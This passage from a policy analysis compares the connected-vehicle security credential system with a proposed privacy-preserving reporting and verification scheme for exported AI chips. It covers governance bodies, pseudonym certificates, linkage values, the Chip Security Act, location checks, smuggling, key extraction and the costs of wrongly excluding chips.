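The design by Brecht and colleagues gave overall responsibility to an SCMS Manager. A company called SCMS Manager LLC now exists. According to the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study, it is a standalone organization that develops and enforces security standards for devices and certificate systems, and checks that they continue to comply. Organizations that operate vehicles or roadside systems, or supply technology for them, can join. Public agencies can become observers for free, but observers can't vote on the organization's work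 or lead its working groups.

Accounts differ on how much authority the company has. ISO/TC 204's *US SCMS Manager Policy* states that the policy "governs" the trust system for V2X in North America. 5GAA, which worked with the company on the draft, describes the policy as an initial version and one of several. 5GAA's description is more detailed and fits better with the lack of a federal rule. Without such a rule, the company's power to enforce standards probably depends on providers and their customers agreeing to them.

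5GAA's draft would tie enforcement to a certificate trust list, a signed list of the root authorities that devices should accept. Several bodies would share the work:

| Body | Job under the draft |
|---|---|
| Policy committee | Prepares changes to the common rules |
| Accredited auditors | Check providers and electors against the rules, and certify devices |
| Trust list committee | Decides which root authorities and electors to list |
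| Electors | Sign the list; at least three of five must do so |

A provider that wants its root authority on the list must first pass an audit. The auditor sends the results to the trust list committee, and if the committee approves, the electors sign a new list. A provider without its own root needs a contract with a provider whose root is on the list.

Each list needs signatures from three of the five electors, so an attacker would have to steal three electors' keys to forge one, and the system could still update the list if two electors were unavailable. But the draft requires electors to sign whenever they get a properly authenticated request, so their signatures wouldn't block a bad committee decision about a provider.

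The committee also directly controls only the root authorities and the electors. Under the draft, the authority that issues certificates to the offices below them, including the LAs, weighs the audit results and decides whether to accept the risk. If one company ran both that authority and the LAs, it would be judging its own LAs. An outside auditor would still see how the LAs worked, but common ownership would not by itself violate the draft, which generally allows roles to be combined.

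### Who pays?

The federal government paid for much of the early work, including CAMP's development work, the pilots and running the proof of concept. Kolleda and colleagues considered three models for a national system: public, private, or a partnership of the two. They also suggested that the government could start the system and later hand most of its operation to private companies.

Development has been closer to the private model. USDOT advises deployers to buy the service from a provider because running an SCMS securely is too complex for most of them. In August 2025, INTEGRITY Security Services (2025) and the road services company P3Mobility announced V2Xpress, a subscription to secure V2X services for connected cars, automated vehicles and mobile devices.

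Certificates are only part of the cost of deploying V2X. 5GAA cites an estimate of $6.5 billion for nationwide deployment, from a plan by ITS America, an industry association. That total doesn't show what a provider would charge for certificates or how much a second, independently run LA would add. Without a mandate, early customers also have to cover the fixed costs of a system designed for hundreds of millions of cars.

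### What goes wrong in operation

Most of the problems that USDOT's course describes are ordinary maintenance failures. The pilots had trouble with interrupted certificate downloads, and the course advises deployers to test what their equipment does in other cases:

| Event | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The connection drops during a download | The car has only part of its supply |
| A roadside unit gets no answer and repeats its request | It gets two certificates when it should have one |
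| A device goes so long without a connection that all its certificates expire | Its software may fail to get new ones |
| A certificate authority's own certificate expires | Devices may no longer trust the access point that could give them the new one |
| A cellular subscription lapses | The device has to connect through the road agency's network |
| The enrollment certificate reaches its expiry date, typically after one to three years | The device needs a successor before it can keep getting certificates |

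Some of these failures can affect many devices at once, because a whole fleet's certificates may depend on one authority's certificate. The course recommends distributing the authority's new certificate well before the old one expires. Otherwise, technicians may have to update the devices by hand.

Network security can also block certificate renewal. Road agencies usually keep roadside equipment off the open internet to protect it from hackers, but the registration authority is outside the agency's network. Roadside units, and vehicles without a cellular connection, need a route through the firewall at least once a week to get new certificates. The course advises agencies to plan for this early, in case they have to redesign the network.

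A maintenance failure can look like misbehavior. Henry's short list of behavior that an early detection system might report includes the use of expired credentials, which a single receiver can notice without radar or reports from other cars. If a car's software failed to switch to the new week's certificates and kept transmitting, nearby cars could report it. A software update would probably fix the car, whereas after revocation the owner would have to go through the full procedure for restoring it to service.

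Stolen keys are a more serious risk for equipment with special permissions. If every roadside unit along an evacuation route could sign evacuation warnings, an attacker who took over one unit could issue a false warning. New York City avoided this by signing such messages centrally, on a dedicated device that protects the keys. The device also checks each message's format, but it can't check whether the contents are true.

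The European system has a regulator's policy and a central trust list, but doubts remain about how it works in practice. Misell (2026) examined its certificate infrastructure in *All Cars Are Broadcasting*, an October 2026 talk that the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, published in November. According to the talk's description, anyone with an ESP32, a cheap chip with a Wi-Fi radio, can send and receive the European messages. Receivers that check signatures should reject messages from an uncertified chip, so the protection depends on every receiver checking signatures.

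According to the description, the talk would also explain how audience members could get their own root authority onto the EU trust list. This could be a weakness, because devices that accept a root also accept the authorities it certifies. If a careless operator joined the list, its mistakes could affect cars that had never dealt with it. But the European list has several levels, which 5GAA describes as a way to phase in compliance and test whether systems work together. A place at a testing level would be much less alarming than one at a level that cars in ordinary traffic rely on, and the description doesn't specify the level.

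## How would the same division of powers work for AI chips?

Each office of the SCMS could have a counterpart for AI chips, and chips could send routine reports that no single office could trace. The main addition would be a way to identify a chip's owner. The vehicle system can exclude a car without learning who owns it, but an export control agency or a treaty inspectorate would usually need the owner's name.

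### What a chip might report

| Subject | What the report might contain | What it would help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The result of a timed exchange with a server at a known place | Whether someone has moved the chip to a forbidden country |
| Configuration | A hash of the chip's firmware, or the number of chips connected to it | Whether the owner has removed a restriction |
| Workload | Whether the chip took part in a training run above a certain size | Whether the owner keeps to an agreed limit on training |

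Location checks use the speed of light. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has copied its key.

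Location has the most political support, because US lawmakers worry about smuggling to China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they don't end up with the Chinese military. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites a case in which prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. At more than $280,000 each, the "chips" were probably whole servers.

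### The law in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way to verify that nobody has diverted the chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By early December, the leaders of both chambers had agreed to put it in the annual defense bill and had secured the last consent they needed, from Senator Tim Scott, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

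The final wording may differ from earlier versions. The most detailed recent one is the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June for the defense bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data center chips. Commerce could choose among several kinds:

- on-site audits or inventories
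- statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks through a trusted server, like the timed exchange described above
- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The text calls the company statements "attestations", but they are different from attestation reports, which the chip itself signs. A company statement keeps the individual chips out of the government's files, but the government has to trust the company.

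The text doesn't require reports on workloads or apply to chips in the United States. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical hardware changes. A reporting system under this law would therefore have to work with the keys and firmware that chips already have. Nvidia's H100 and its successors are suited to this because each chip leaves the factory with a unique private key that can sign statements about its firmware.

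Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, so the evidence is one supporter's account of a conversation.

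The planned budget is small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require 10 additional employees and $12 million through 2031. That covers writing regulations, processing licenses and finding unlicensed exporters, but not running a reporting system with several independent offices.

### Why owners would want pseudonyms

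Huizenga's text of the bill would allow Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current end user, which suggests that reports would have names attached. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, argues that this record should be mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

An occasional inventory reveals little about what an owner does with its chips, but hourly reports would reveal much more. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips and each one reports under its serial number. Whoever holds the reports can see how many chips the company has and when it adds more. If 20,000 of them start working at full load in the same hour and continue for two months, the company is probably training a large model. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would want that information, and they would have to break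 into only one database to get it. A cloud company's reports would also disclose its customers' activity.

If the chips reported under pseudonyms, the agency could still check each report against the limits and count how many valid ones arrived each hour, but it couldn't tell which reports came from the same chip. Huizenga's text leaves some room for such a system, because Commerce would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it later developed stricter requirements.

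### The offices and who could run them

| Vehicle system | Chip counterpart | Kinds of body that could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Device configuration manager and enrollment certificate authority | Factory enrollment, which gives each chip a long-term certificate and files it with the serial number | The chip's designer, a contract manufacturer or a certification laboratory |
| Location obscurer proxy | A relay that hides the data center's network address | A network operator or a nonprofit organization |
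| Registration authority (RA) | The office that checks enrollment certificates, shuffles requests and delivers pseudonym certificates | An industry consortium, a certificate company or a licensing agency |
| Pseudonym certificate authority (PCA) | The office that signs pseudonym certificates | A certificate company or a national standards institute |
| Two linkage authorities (LAs) | Two offices that each supply half of every linkage value | Two governments, or an auditing firm and a trade association |
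| Receiving cars | A collector that checks the hourly reports | An export control agency, a treaty secretariat or an auditor |
| Misbehavior authority (MA) | An investigator that follows up failed reports | An export control agency or a treaty inspectorate |

The rules Brecht and colleagues set for separating the vehicle offices would require at least four organizations for AI chips, because the PCA, the MA and the two LAs must all be separate from one another. It would take five to separate the RA from the LAs as well, which prevents the attack with repeated half-values described earlier.

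Chips add another reason for separation. The factory's records connect a long-term certificate to a serial number and a buyer, and the RA's records connect pseudonym certificates to the long-term certificate through the request hashes. If the chip's maker also ran the RA, it would need only a request hash from the PCA to trace a report to a buyer. In the vehicle system, car ownership records are kept outside the SCMS.

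The collector would also have more data than any vehicle office, because it would receive every report from every chip, not only the suspicious ones. If a separate organization ran the collector and forwarded only the failed reports, the MA would see about as much as its vehicle counterpart does.

### A routine report

The following illustrative protocol applies the vehicle procedure to chips. It doesn't come from a bill, a standard or a published proposal.

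Suppose that a chip signs one report an hour. Over 52 weeks of 168 hours, that makes 8,736 reports a year, each under its own certificate. The chip obtains the certificates much as a car does:

1. At the factory, the chip generates its enrollment key pair. The maker issues the enrollment certificate and files it with the chip's serial number. When the maker sells the chip, it adds the buyer.
2. When the chip first starts up in a data center, it sends the RA a single request through the relay.
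3. The RA, the LAs and the PCA turn this request into 8,736 certificates with split linkage values, using the same shuffling and encryption as for cars.

A year's supply of certificates for one chip would take up about 1 megabyte if each were 117 bytes, the size NHTSA expected for vehicle certificates. A million chips would need 8.7 billion certificates a year, about 3 percent of what the SCMS would issue at full size.

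Each certificate is valid for only one hour, and the chip uses it once. A tampered chip therefore couldn't pose as several chips, and two reports can't be linked by a shared certificate.

In hour 9 of week 30, the chip might send this report:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | Week 30, hour 9 |
| Firmware | A hash that is on the approved list |
| Region | Passed |
| Training run above the agreed size | No |
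| Certificate | Valid for week 30, hour 9, with a 9-byte linkage value |
| Signature | Made with the private key for this certificate |

The collector checks that the PCA issued the certificate, that it is valid for this hour, that the signature is correct and that the contents are within the limits. It also looks up the linkage value in its table of listed chips. If everything passes, it files the report. The next report arrives an hour later with a new key and linkage value, and nothing in the certificate shows that the same chip sent both reports.

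A report's contents must not reveal which chip sent it either. If each report included the total number of operations the chip had performed, for example, the collector could link a chip's reports by finding totals that grew by a plausible amount each hour. Reports should therefore contain coarse answers such as "passed", just as NHTSA wanted to leave out details that would single out a car.

Location is the hardest field to protect. The server that times the reply needs a direct connection to the chip, and the chip has to sign the reply, so the server's operator can see which network address used which certificate that hour and could group the certificates by data center. Someone other than the collector would have to run this server and should pass on only whether the check succeeded.

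### A suspicion and a yes-or-no answer

Suppose six reports in week 30 fail the region check because the replies took too long, and the collector forwards them to the MA. The chips may be outside the approved region, or they may be inside it with a bad connection. It matters whether six chips each failed once or one chip failed six times.

As in the vehicle system, the MA asks the PCA for the encrypted half-values behind the six linkage values. It then asks one LA to compare them in pairs:

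| Report | Hour of week 30 | Does it come from the same chip as report A? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | |
| B | 11 | Yes |
| C | 11 | The MA doesn't need to ask |
| D | 12 | Yes |
| E | 13 | Yes |
| F | 14 | Yes |

Reports B and C are from the same hour, and a chip has only one certificate per hour, so they must come from different chips. Since B came from the same chip as A, C did not. With four questions, the MA has therefore learned that one chip failed five times in a row and another failed once. The MA still doesn't know which chips they are, who owns them, or which of the many successful reports they sent.

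The single failure was probably a network delay. The other five justify a closer look, but they could have an innocent cause, such as a damaged cable that forced traffic onto a longer route. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could require reports of failed checks, but the rule would have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism first.

The MA could ask the chip's owner for an explanation without learning who the owner is. It would get the request hash for one of the reports from the PCA and send that hash to the RA with a message. The RA would deliver the message with the chip's next certificates, and the reply could come back the same way. The RA would learn that the chip was under investigation, but it wouldn't have to see the evidence, and it couldn't read the message if the MA encrypted it to the chip.

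### Following one chip

If the explanation doesn't convince the MA, it can ask both LAs for the chip's seeds for week 30 and send them to the collector as one list entry. The collector can then compute the chip's linkage values from that week on:

| Weeks | Reports | What the entry reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 29 | 4,872 | Nothing |
| 30 | 168 | Which reports came from this chip, including those before the first failure |
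| 31 to 52 | 3,696 | The same, as the reports arrive |

The MA can now see whether the chip keeps failing the region check, whether someone has changed its firmware and whether it stops reporting. The other chips' reports stay unlinkable. The entry doesn't have to be public, because only the collector needs it, whereas every car needs the revocation list.

Since each certificate is valid for one hour, the LAs could also hash the seeds forward every hour instead of every week. An entry would then reveal nothing from before the hour it was listed, and the MA would already have linked the suspicious reports by asking about them. For a shorter investigation, the linkage hooks proposed for cars would let the LAs expose one week at a time.

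Excluding a chip would have less effect than excluding a car. The RA could refuse it new certificates and the collector could reject its reports, but the chip would go on computing. Any penalty would have to fall on the owner, such as a fine or the loss of export licenses.

### 70 kilobytes or 40 bytes

Without linkage values, the MA would have to list each of the chip's certificates separately. At 8 bytes per certificate, a year's list would take 69,888 bytes, roughly 1,750 times the size of a 40-byte entry with two seeds.

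| What the list contains | One chip for a year | 10,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every certificate | 70 KB | 699 MB |
| Two seeds and two LA identifiers | 40 bytes | 400 KB |

The difference matters less for chips than for cars, because a server with a gigabit connection could download 699 MB in about six seconds. The short list also requires some computing. For 10,000 entries, the collector would compute about 3.4 million half-values a week, which takes a few seconds, and store a 15 MB table.

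For chips, the stronger argument for seeds is that more offices have to agree. The MA could list certificates one by one with help from only the RA and the PCA, but to get the seeds it also needs both LAs. This protects owners only if the RA and the PCA refuse to compile the list of individual certificates.

### Adding a name

To name the owner of a chip, the RA would have to release the enrollment record that it keeps from the MA in the vehicle system, and the maker would have to release its sales record:

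1. The MA sends the PCA the linkage value from a suspicious report, and the PCA returns the request hash and the RA's address.
2. The MA sends the hash to the RA, which returns the enrollment certificate.
3. The MA sends the enrollment certificate to the maker, which looks up the serial number and returns the sales record.

The sales record identifies only the first buyer. Chips pass through distributors and server makers, and a smuggler may buy them through a front company, so the MA might have to trace a series of sales. If Commerce kept the register of locations and end users that Huizenga's text allows, the MA could look up the current user there. That would be quicker but would remove a safeguard. If Commerce also ran the MA, it would need only the PCA's answer and the RA's record to name the user of any exported chip.

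| What the MA wants to do | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Find out whether two reports came from one chip | PCA and one LA |
| Follow a chip's reports from now on | PCA, RA and both LAs |
| Name the first buyer | PCA, RA and the maker |

The LAs aren't involved in identifying a chip's owner, so splitting the linkage values between them doesn't protect the owner's name. An MA could name a chip's buyer after a single report, without contacting an LA.

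### Where a further approval would sit

Each naming could require approval from a judge, an independent panel or a council of treaty members. The approval could come before the maker releases the sales record, or earlier, before the RA releases the enrollment certificate.

If it came only at the maker, the MA would already have the enrollment certificate, which stays the same for years. The MA could compare it with those from earlier cases or look it up in another register, and might find the owner without the maker's help. An approval at the RA would prevent this. It could work as follows:

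1. The MA gives the approver the five failed reports, the LA's answers and the request hash. The PCA has signed the hash together with the linkage value, so the approver can check that they belong together.
2. If the approver agrees, it signs a permission that contains the request hash and an expiry date. The permission can't unlock the record of any other chip.
3. The RA checks the permission and sends the enrollment certificate to the maker, encrypted so that the MA can't read it.
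4. The maker sends the MA the buyer's name.

The approver sees the evidence but doesn't learn who owns the chip. The RA learns which chip it is without seeing the evidence, and the maker learns that one of its customers is under investigation. In CoPRA, the European proposal described earlier, a data protection agency must similarly approve a request before the police can identify a driver.

These permissions work only if the RA requires them, because it has the enrollment certificate and could hand it over without permission. A stricter version would borrow from V-tokens by having the RA keep each chip's enrollment certificate only in encrypted form, with several approvers each holding a share of the key. A hacker who copied the RA's database, or a court that ordered the RA to hand it over, would get no names or serial numbers without the approvers' help. This design would not stop a dishonest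 RA from keeping its own copy of the certificate when the chip first enrolled.

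## Where does the comparison between cars and AI chips break down?

The vehicle system's cryptography would work as well in a chip as in a car, but its designers assumed that the devices would belong to many different owners, connect rarely, and operate around other devices that could notice a false message, and that a mistake would do little harm. AI chips differ on each of these points.

### Few owners to hide among

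A car's pseudonym hides it among up to 300 million vehicles, most of which belong to different people. AI chips are also numerous. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

AI chips have far fewer owners than cars do. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

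Suppose the registration authority (RA) shuffles 10,000 certificate requests for the same hour, one from each of 10,000 chips. One owner has 8,000 of the chips, and 40 others have 50 each. In a batch from 10,000 private cars, almost every request would come from a different owner.

| | 10,000 cars | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Owners in the batch | About 10,000 | 41 |
| Chance that the best guess at a request's owner is right | 0.01% | 80% |
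| Chance that two requests have the same owner | Close to zero | 64% |

The shuffle still prevents the pseudonym certificate authority (PCA) from telling which chip sent which request. But if one owner has 80 percent of all the chips, anyone who guesses that a request came from that owner will be right 80 percent of the time, however large the batch is.

The RA could add decoy requests until every owner seemed to have 8,000 chips. A server could handle the resulting 328,000 requests, of which 10,000 would be real. But the decoys would never send reports, so anyone looking at the reports could still guess a chip's owner correctly 80 percent of the time. Making the decoys send reports too would prevent the collector from counting the real chips.

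The 80 percent comes from market shares, which analysts already estimate without seeing any reports. Pseudonyms still hide which of the 8,000 chips sent a report and what else that chip did. They protect small owners best, because a guess that a report came from a particular owner of 50 chips would be right only 0.5 percent of the time.

This defense works for single reports but not for large groups of them. If 100,000 chips report in the same hour that they have joined a training run above the agreed size, only a few companies could own them. Location narrows the choice further, because a report that identified the site would usually identify the owner too. Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large data centers in operation or under construction in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Together they have the computing power of about 12 million Nvidia H100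 chips, or about 200,000 per site.

The owner of an AI chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. To find out who ran a suspicious workload, investigators would also need the cloud company's customer records.

### No outside witnesses

Other cars can check a car's reported position against their own radar and maps. If a chip falsely reports that it took no part in a large training run, the only devices likely to have evidence against it are other chips in the same building, which usually belong to the same owner.

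Location is the exception, because a server outside the building can time the chip's reply. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes this method and physical inspections as the most feasible ways to verify location. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing did in any of them.

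But CSET also recommends that a single body know where every chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, even after the chip changes hands. The vehicle system avoids giving any one office that much information. CSET's proposal would still have a separate trusted party run the timing servers.

Checking workloads is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, and the other five could supply some of the missing witnesses:

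| Possible witness | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that intercept data between chips | A workload that differs from the declared one | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with trusted computers that rerun some of the work | Undeclared computing, or a false account of a training run | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
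| Interviews with staff | Any kind of violation | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence agencies | Any kind of violation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The measures that rely on people are closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues expect violators could get around the technical measures until research makes substantial progress.

Power meters can provide outside evidence of undeclared chips, but an owner could still hide some. A chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. A site with 50,000 busy chips should therefore draw about 100 megawatts, and 5,000 undeclared chips would add 10. If the estimate could be off by 5 percent, however, an owner could hide 2,500 chips within the error, and more by running the declared chips below full load.

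A power meter can't identify what chips are computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that climate simulations and other heavy computing can look like AI training, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Software that also uses network and processor data has recognized training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise what they are running.

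Outside witnesses such as power meters also weaken the pseudonyms, because each meter is attached to a building with a known owner. A separate office could read the meters and release only whether the power use matched the number of reporting chips. It would need the number of chips at each site, which the operator of the timing servers could supply. If the office and the operator pooled their records, they could group reports by data center and identify the owners, so they would have to be different organizations.

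*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme that might reveal less. Rival states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a jointly verified data center to analyze the results without exposing the underlying data. This could supply the missing evidence, but it would be a much larger project than issuing certificates.

### Connected chips don't need a revocation list

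Linkage seeds solve a problem that most data center chips don't have. Cars connect rarely and carry years of certificates, so receivers need a short revocation list in which one entry covers thousands of a car's certificates. A chip that is always online could collect one day's 24 certificates at a time, about 2.8 kilobytes. The RA could exclude the chip within a day by refusing to send more, and could reverse a mistake the next day.

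The misbehavior authority (MA) could still tell whether several failed reports came from one chip, because the registration authority (RA) and the pseudonym certificate authority (PCA) can compare request hashes. The linkage authorities (LAs) would then only add a further check on improper requests, and owners would have to decide whether that check was worth the cost.

A chip without certificates can still compute, so some proposals would make the chip's operation depend on renewed approval. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip may perform a limited number of operations before it needs outside approval to continue. The license could arrive on physical media, so even a military cluster with no internet connection could comply.

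*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the license check into the chip's circuits. In Ansari's description, thousands of small security blocks would each control some essential circuits. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-level controls of this kind would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Chips already in use would not have the blocks.

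The Chip Security Act would not require such a switch, but the wording its supporters quote would not prohibit a manufacturer from adding one. That wording only states that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning. *The Chip Security Act*, the supporters' page that quotes it, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

Smuggled chips are the hardest case, because a smuggler can keep them offline. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Refusing certificates has no effect on a chip that never requests them, and investigators can't use linkage values to find it, because there are no reports to link.

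The RA knows which enrolled chips have stopped collecting certificates, and this could be a clue that they were smuggled. But chips also stop collecting them when they break, move or sit in storage. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. If chips are distributed in the same way, about 5.6 million of the 20 million are abroad. Suppose that 1 percent of these, or 56,000, stop collecting certificates each month for ordinary reasons. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, or about 19,000 a month. If those chips also stopped collecting certificates, they would make up about a quarter of the chips that stop each month.

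That is a useful lead for inspectors but not grounds for a penalty. Investigators would start from a known device and try to locate it, so the misbehavior authority would need the enrollment and sales records rather than help from the linkage authorities. A smuggled chip that was never enrolled would not leave even this clue.

### An investigator wants the past

The vehicle system keeps a revoked car's earlier trips private, because a sensor failure in March is no reason to reveal where the driver went in January. But someone investigating a secret training run may first hear about it after it has ended, and so may need to trace what the chips did earlier.

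Suppose an owner trains a forbidden model on 10,000 chips from week 20 through week 29, and a whistleblower reports it in week 30. Seeds from week 30 would link none of the reports that the chips sent during the run, while seeds from week 20 would link all 16.8 million of them (1,680 hourly reports from each chip).

In the design by Brecht and colleagues, the LAs keep each device's initial seed, so they could release the older ones too. For chips, how much of the past to keep would be a policy choice:

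| Seed that each LA keeps | How far back investigators could go | What a thief with both LAs' seeds could link |
|---|---|---|
| The first one, permanently | To the chip's first report | Every chip's entire past and future |
| The one from 26 weeks ago, hashed forward each week | 26 weeks | The last 26 weeks and the future |
| Only the current week's | The start of the current week | The current week and the future |

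In all three cases, each LA would store about 320 megabytes for 20 million chips. The collector would also have to keep the old reports. At about 175 billion reports a year and 300 bytes each, they would take up 52 terabytes a year, which is affordable. The main drawback is the risk to honest owners, because a hacker or a government with the seeds and the reports could reconstruct when each chip in the system was active.

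A 26-week window would cover many large training runs and limit this risk. As with cars, it would work only if the RA also updated its encrypted copies of the seeds. Releasing the seeds for week 20 would also expose everything the chips reported after the run. Releasing linkage hooks for weeks 20 to 29 instead would avoid this and take only 3.2 megabytes for all 10,000 chips.

Even a complete history might prove little. Reports with coarse answers would show that the chips were active at the same time, but if the firmware answered the training question falsely, investigators who linked the reports would only have 1,680 false answers from each chip. They would need logs to find out what the chips computed.

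The owner could store these logs, and each of the chip's reports would include a hash of that hour's log combined with a secret random number, so that nobody could guess the log's contents or link the reports. If an investigation were approved, the owner would hand over the logs and random numbers, and investigators could check them against the hashes. They could then rerun samples of the work on trusted computers, as Baker and colleagues discuss.

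This would let investigators examine past reports without the LAs keeping old seeds, because the owner could identify its own reports. A guilty owner might refuse or claim to have lost the logs. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear nonproliferation rules do. But investigators would first have to know which owner to ask, which they could learn from a whistleblower but not from a single suspicious report.

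### States, large companies and chip makers

Brecht and colleagues assume that secure hardware protects a car's private keys, but the owner of a data center could have specialists spend months in a laboratory trying to extract a chip's keys. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly considers an attack by a secret, privately run project with a billion dollars. In its more ambitious scenario, the attacker is a state that has physical access to the chips, may have helped design or manufacture them, and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography.

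An extracted key would let another computer sign reports as if it were the chip. For example, a computer in Malaysia could answer the timing server while the real chip ran in China. An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, so a laboratory extracting keys for $3,400 each would add only 10 percent to a smuggler's costs.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognizing chips by their physical characteristics instead of their keys. The method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. It would make a copied key much less useful, but it would also make the pseudonyms ineffective, because whoever measured the fingerprint would recognize the chip every time, as with radio fingerprinting of cars.

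Ansari argues that chips should be tamper-evident but don't have to be tamper-proof. A break-in would leave traces that inspectors can find, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards. This works well for a company that admits inspectors, because it would risk getting caught with thousands of damaged chips. It doesn't help with smuggled chips that no inspector will see.

As with cars, a state could compel several offices at once if they were all under its jurisdiction. To prevent this, two rival governments could each run one LA, but either could then block any investigation, including one into its own chips, by refusing to answer.

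Cryptographers can soften this trade-off by splitting a secret among five bodies so that any three can recover it. If the seeds were split this way, three bodies would have to collude to abuse the system, and three would have to withhold their shares to block it. But it may be hard to find five organizations that one government can't control, and the records of the RA and the PCA would need the same protection.

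Another problem is that few companies make the chips. Nvidia accounts for more than 66 percent of the AI computing power in use, so it could hold the enrollment and sales records for most of that power. Nvidia also depends on the customers it would have to name. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief financial officer has said that five large cloud companies and data center operators account for a little over half of its data center revenue.

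Google designs chips that it mostly uses in its own data centers. Epoch AI estimates that these chips had the computing power of almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the MA asked Google who owned one, it would alert the company under investigation. An independent body could hold the records instead, but someone would still have to verify that Google had enrolled every chip.

### The cost of a wrong exclusion

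A car whose credentials are wrongly revoked can still drive. The vehicle system's designers saw no direct danger to life in wrongful revocations because the warnings only go to drivers.

The harm from wrongly excluding a chip depends on what exclusion does. If the collector only rejects the chip's reports, the owner has to do some paperwork. If a license controls whether the chip runs, a mistake can shut down a data center. At $34,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3.4 billion. Epoch AI found that the last frontier AI model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. Spread over that period, the chips alone cost about $2.4 million a day.

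Excluding AI chips could cause a much larger total loss than excluding cars. Thousands of chips work together in a large training run, so excluding a few could interrupt the whole run until the operator replaced them. A cloud company's customers would lose service over a dispute that didn't involve them, and if a hospital relied on the service, the interruption could endanger patients.

Automatic exclusion would also cause frequent mistakes. If one in a million of the 175 billion yearly reports failed by accident, there would be about 480 false alarms a day.

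The licensing office would be a target too. An attacker who stopped it from issuing licenses could eventually shut down every chip that depended on it, including those whose owners had followed every rule. Longer licenses would help. If chips renewed 14-day licenses every week, they could run for at least seven days during an outage, but a chip that the office had decided to exclude could also run for up to two more weeks.

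The obvious way to avoid these problems is to give the reporting system no power to switch chips off. Owners would face penalties only after a hearing, and their chips would keep running in the meantime. This is reasonable for export controls, where a delay of a few weeks rarely matters much. It is less suitable for a treaty meant to stop dangerous training runs, because a run might finish before the hearing.

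*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes the opposite choice. If the treaty's technical body could not be sufficiently sure that chips were not doing prohibited work, the owner would have to power them off, and inspectors or other approved methods would verify that they stayed off. Owners could therefore lose the use of their chips without being accused of a violation. For systems that can both verify and enforce, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make wrongful shutdowns less likely, but each additional approval would delay justified ones.
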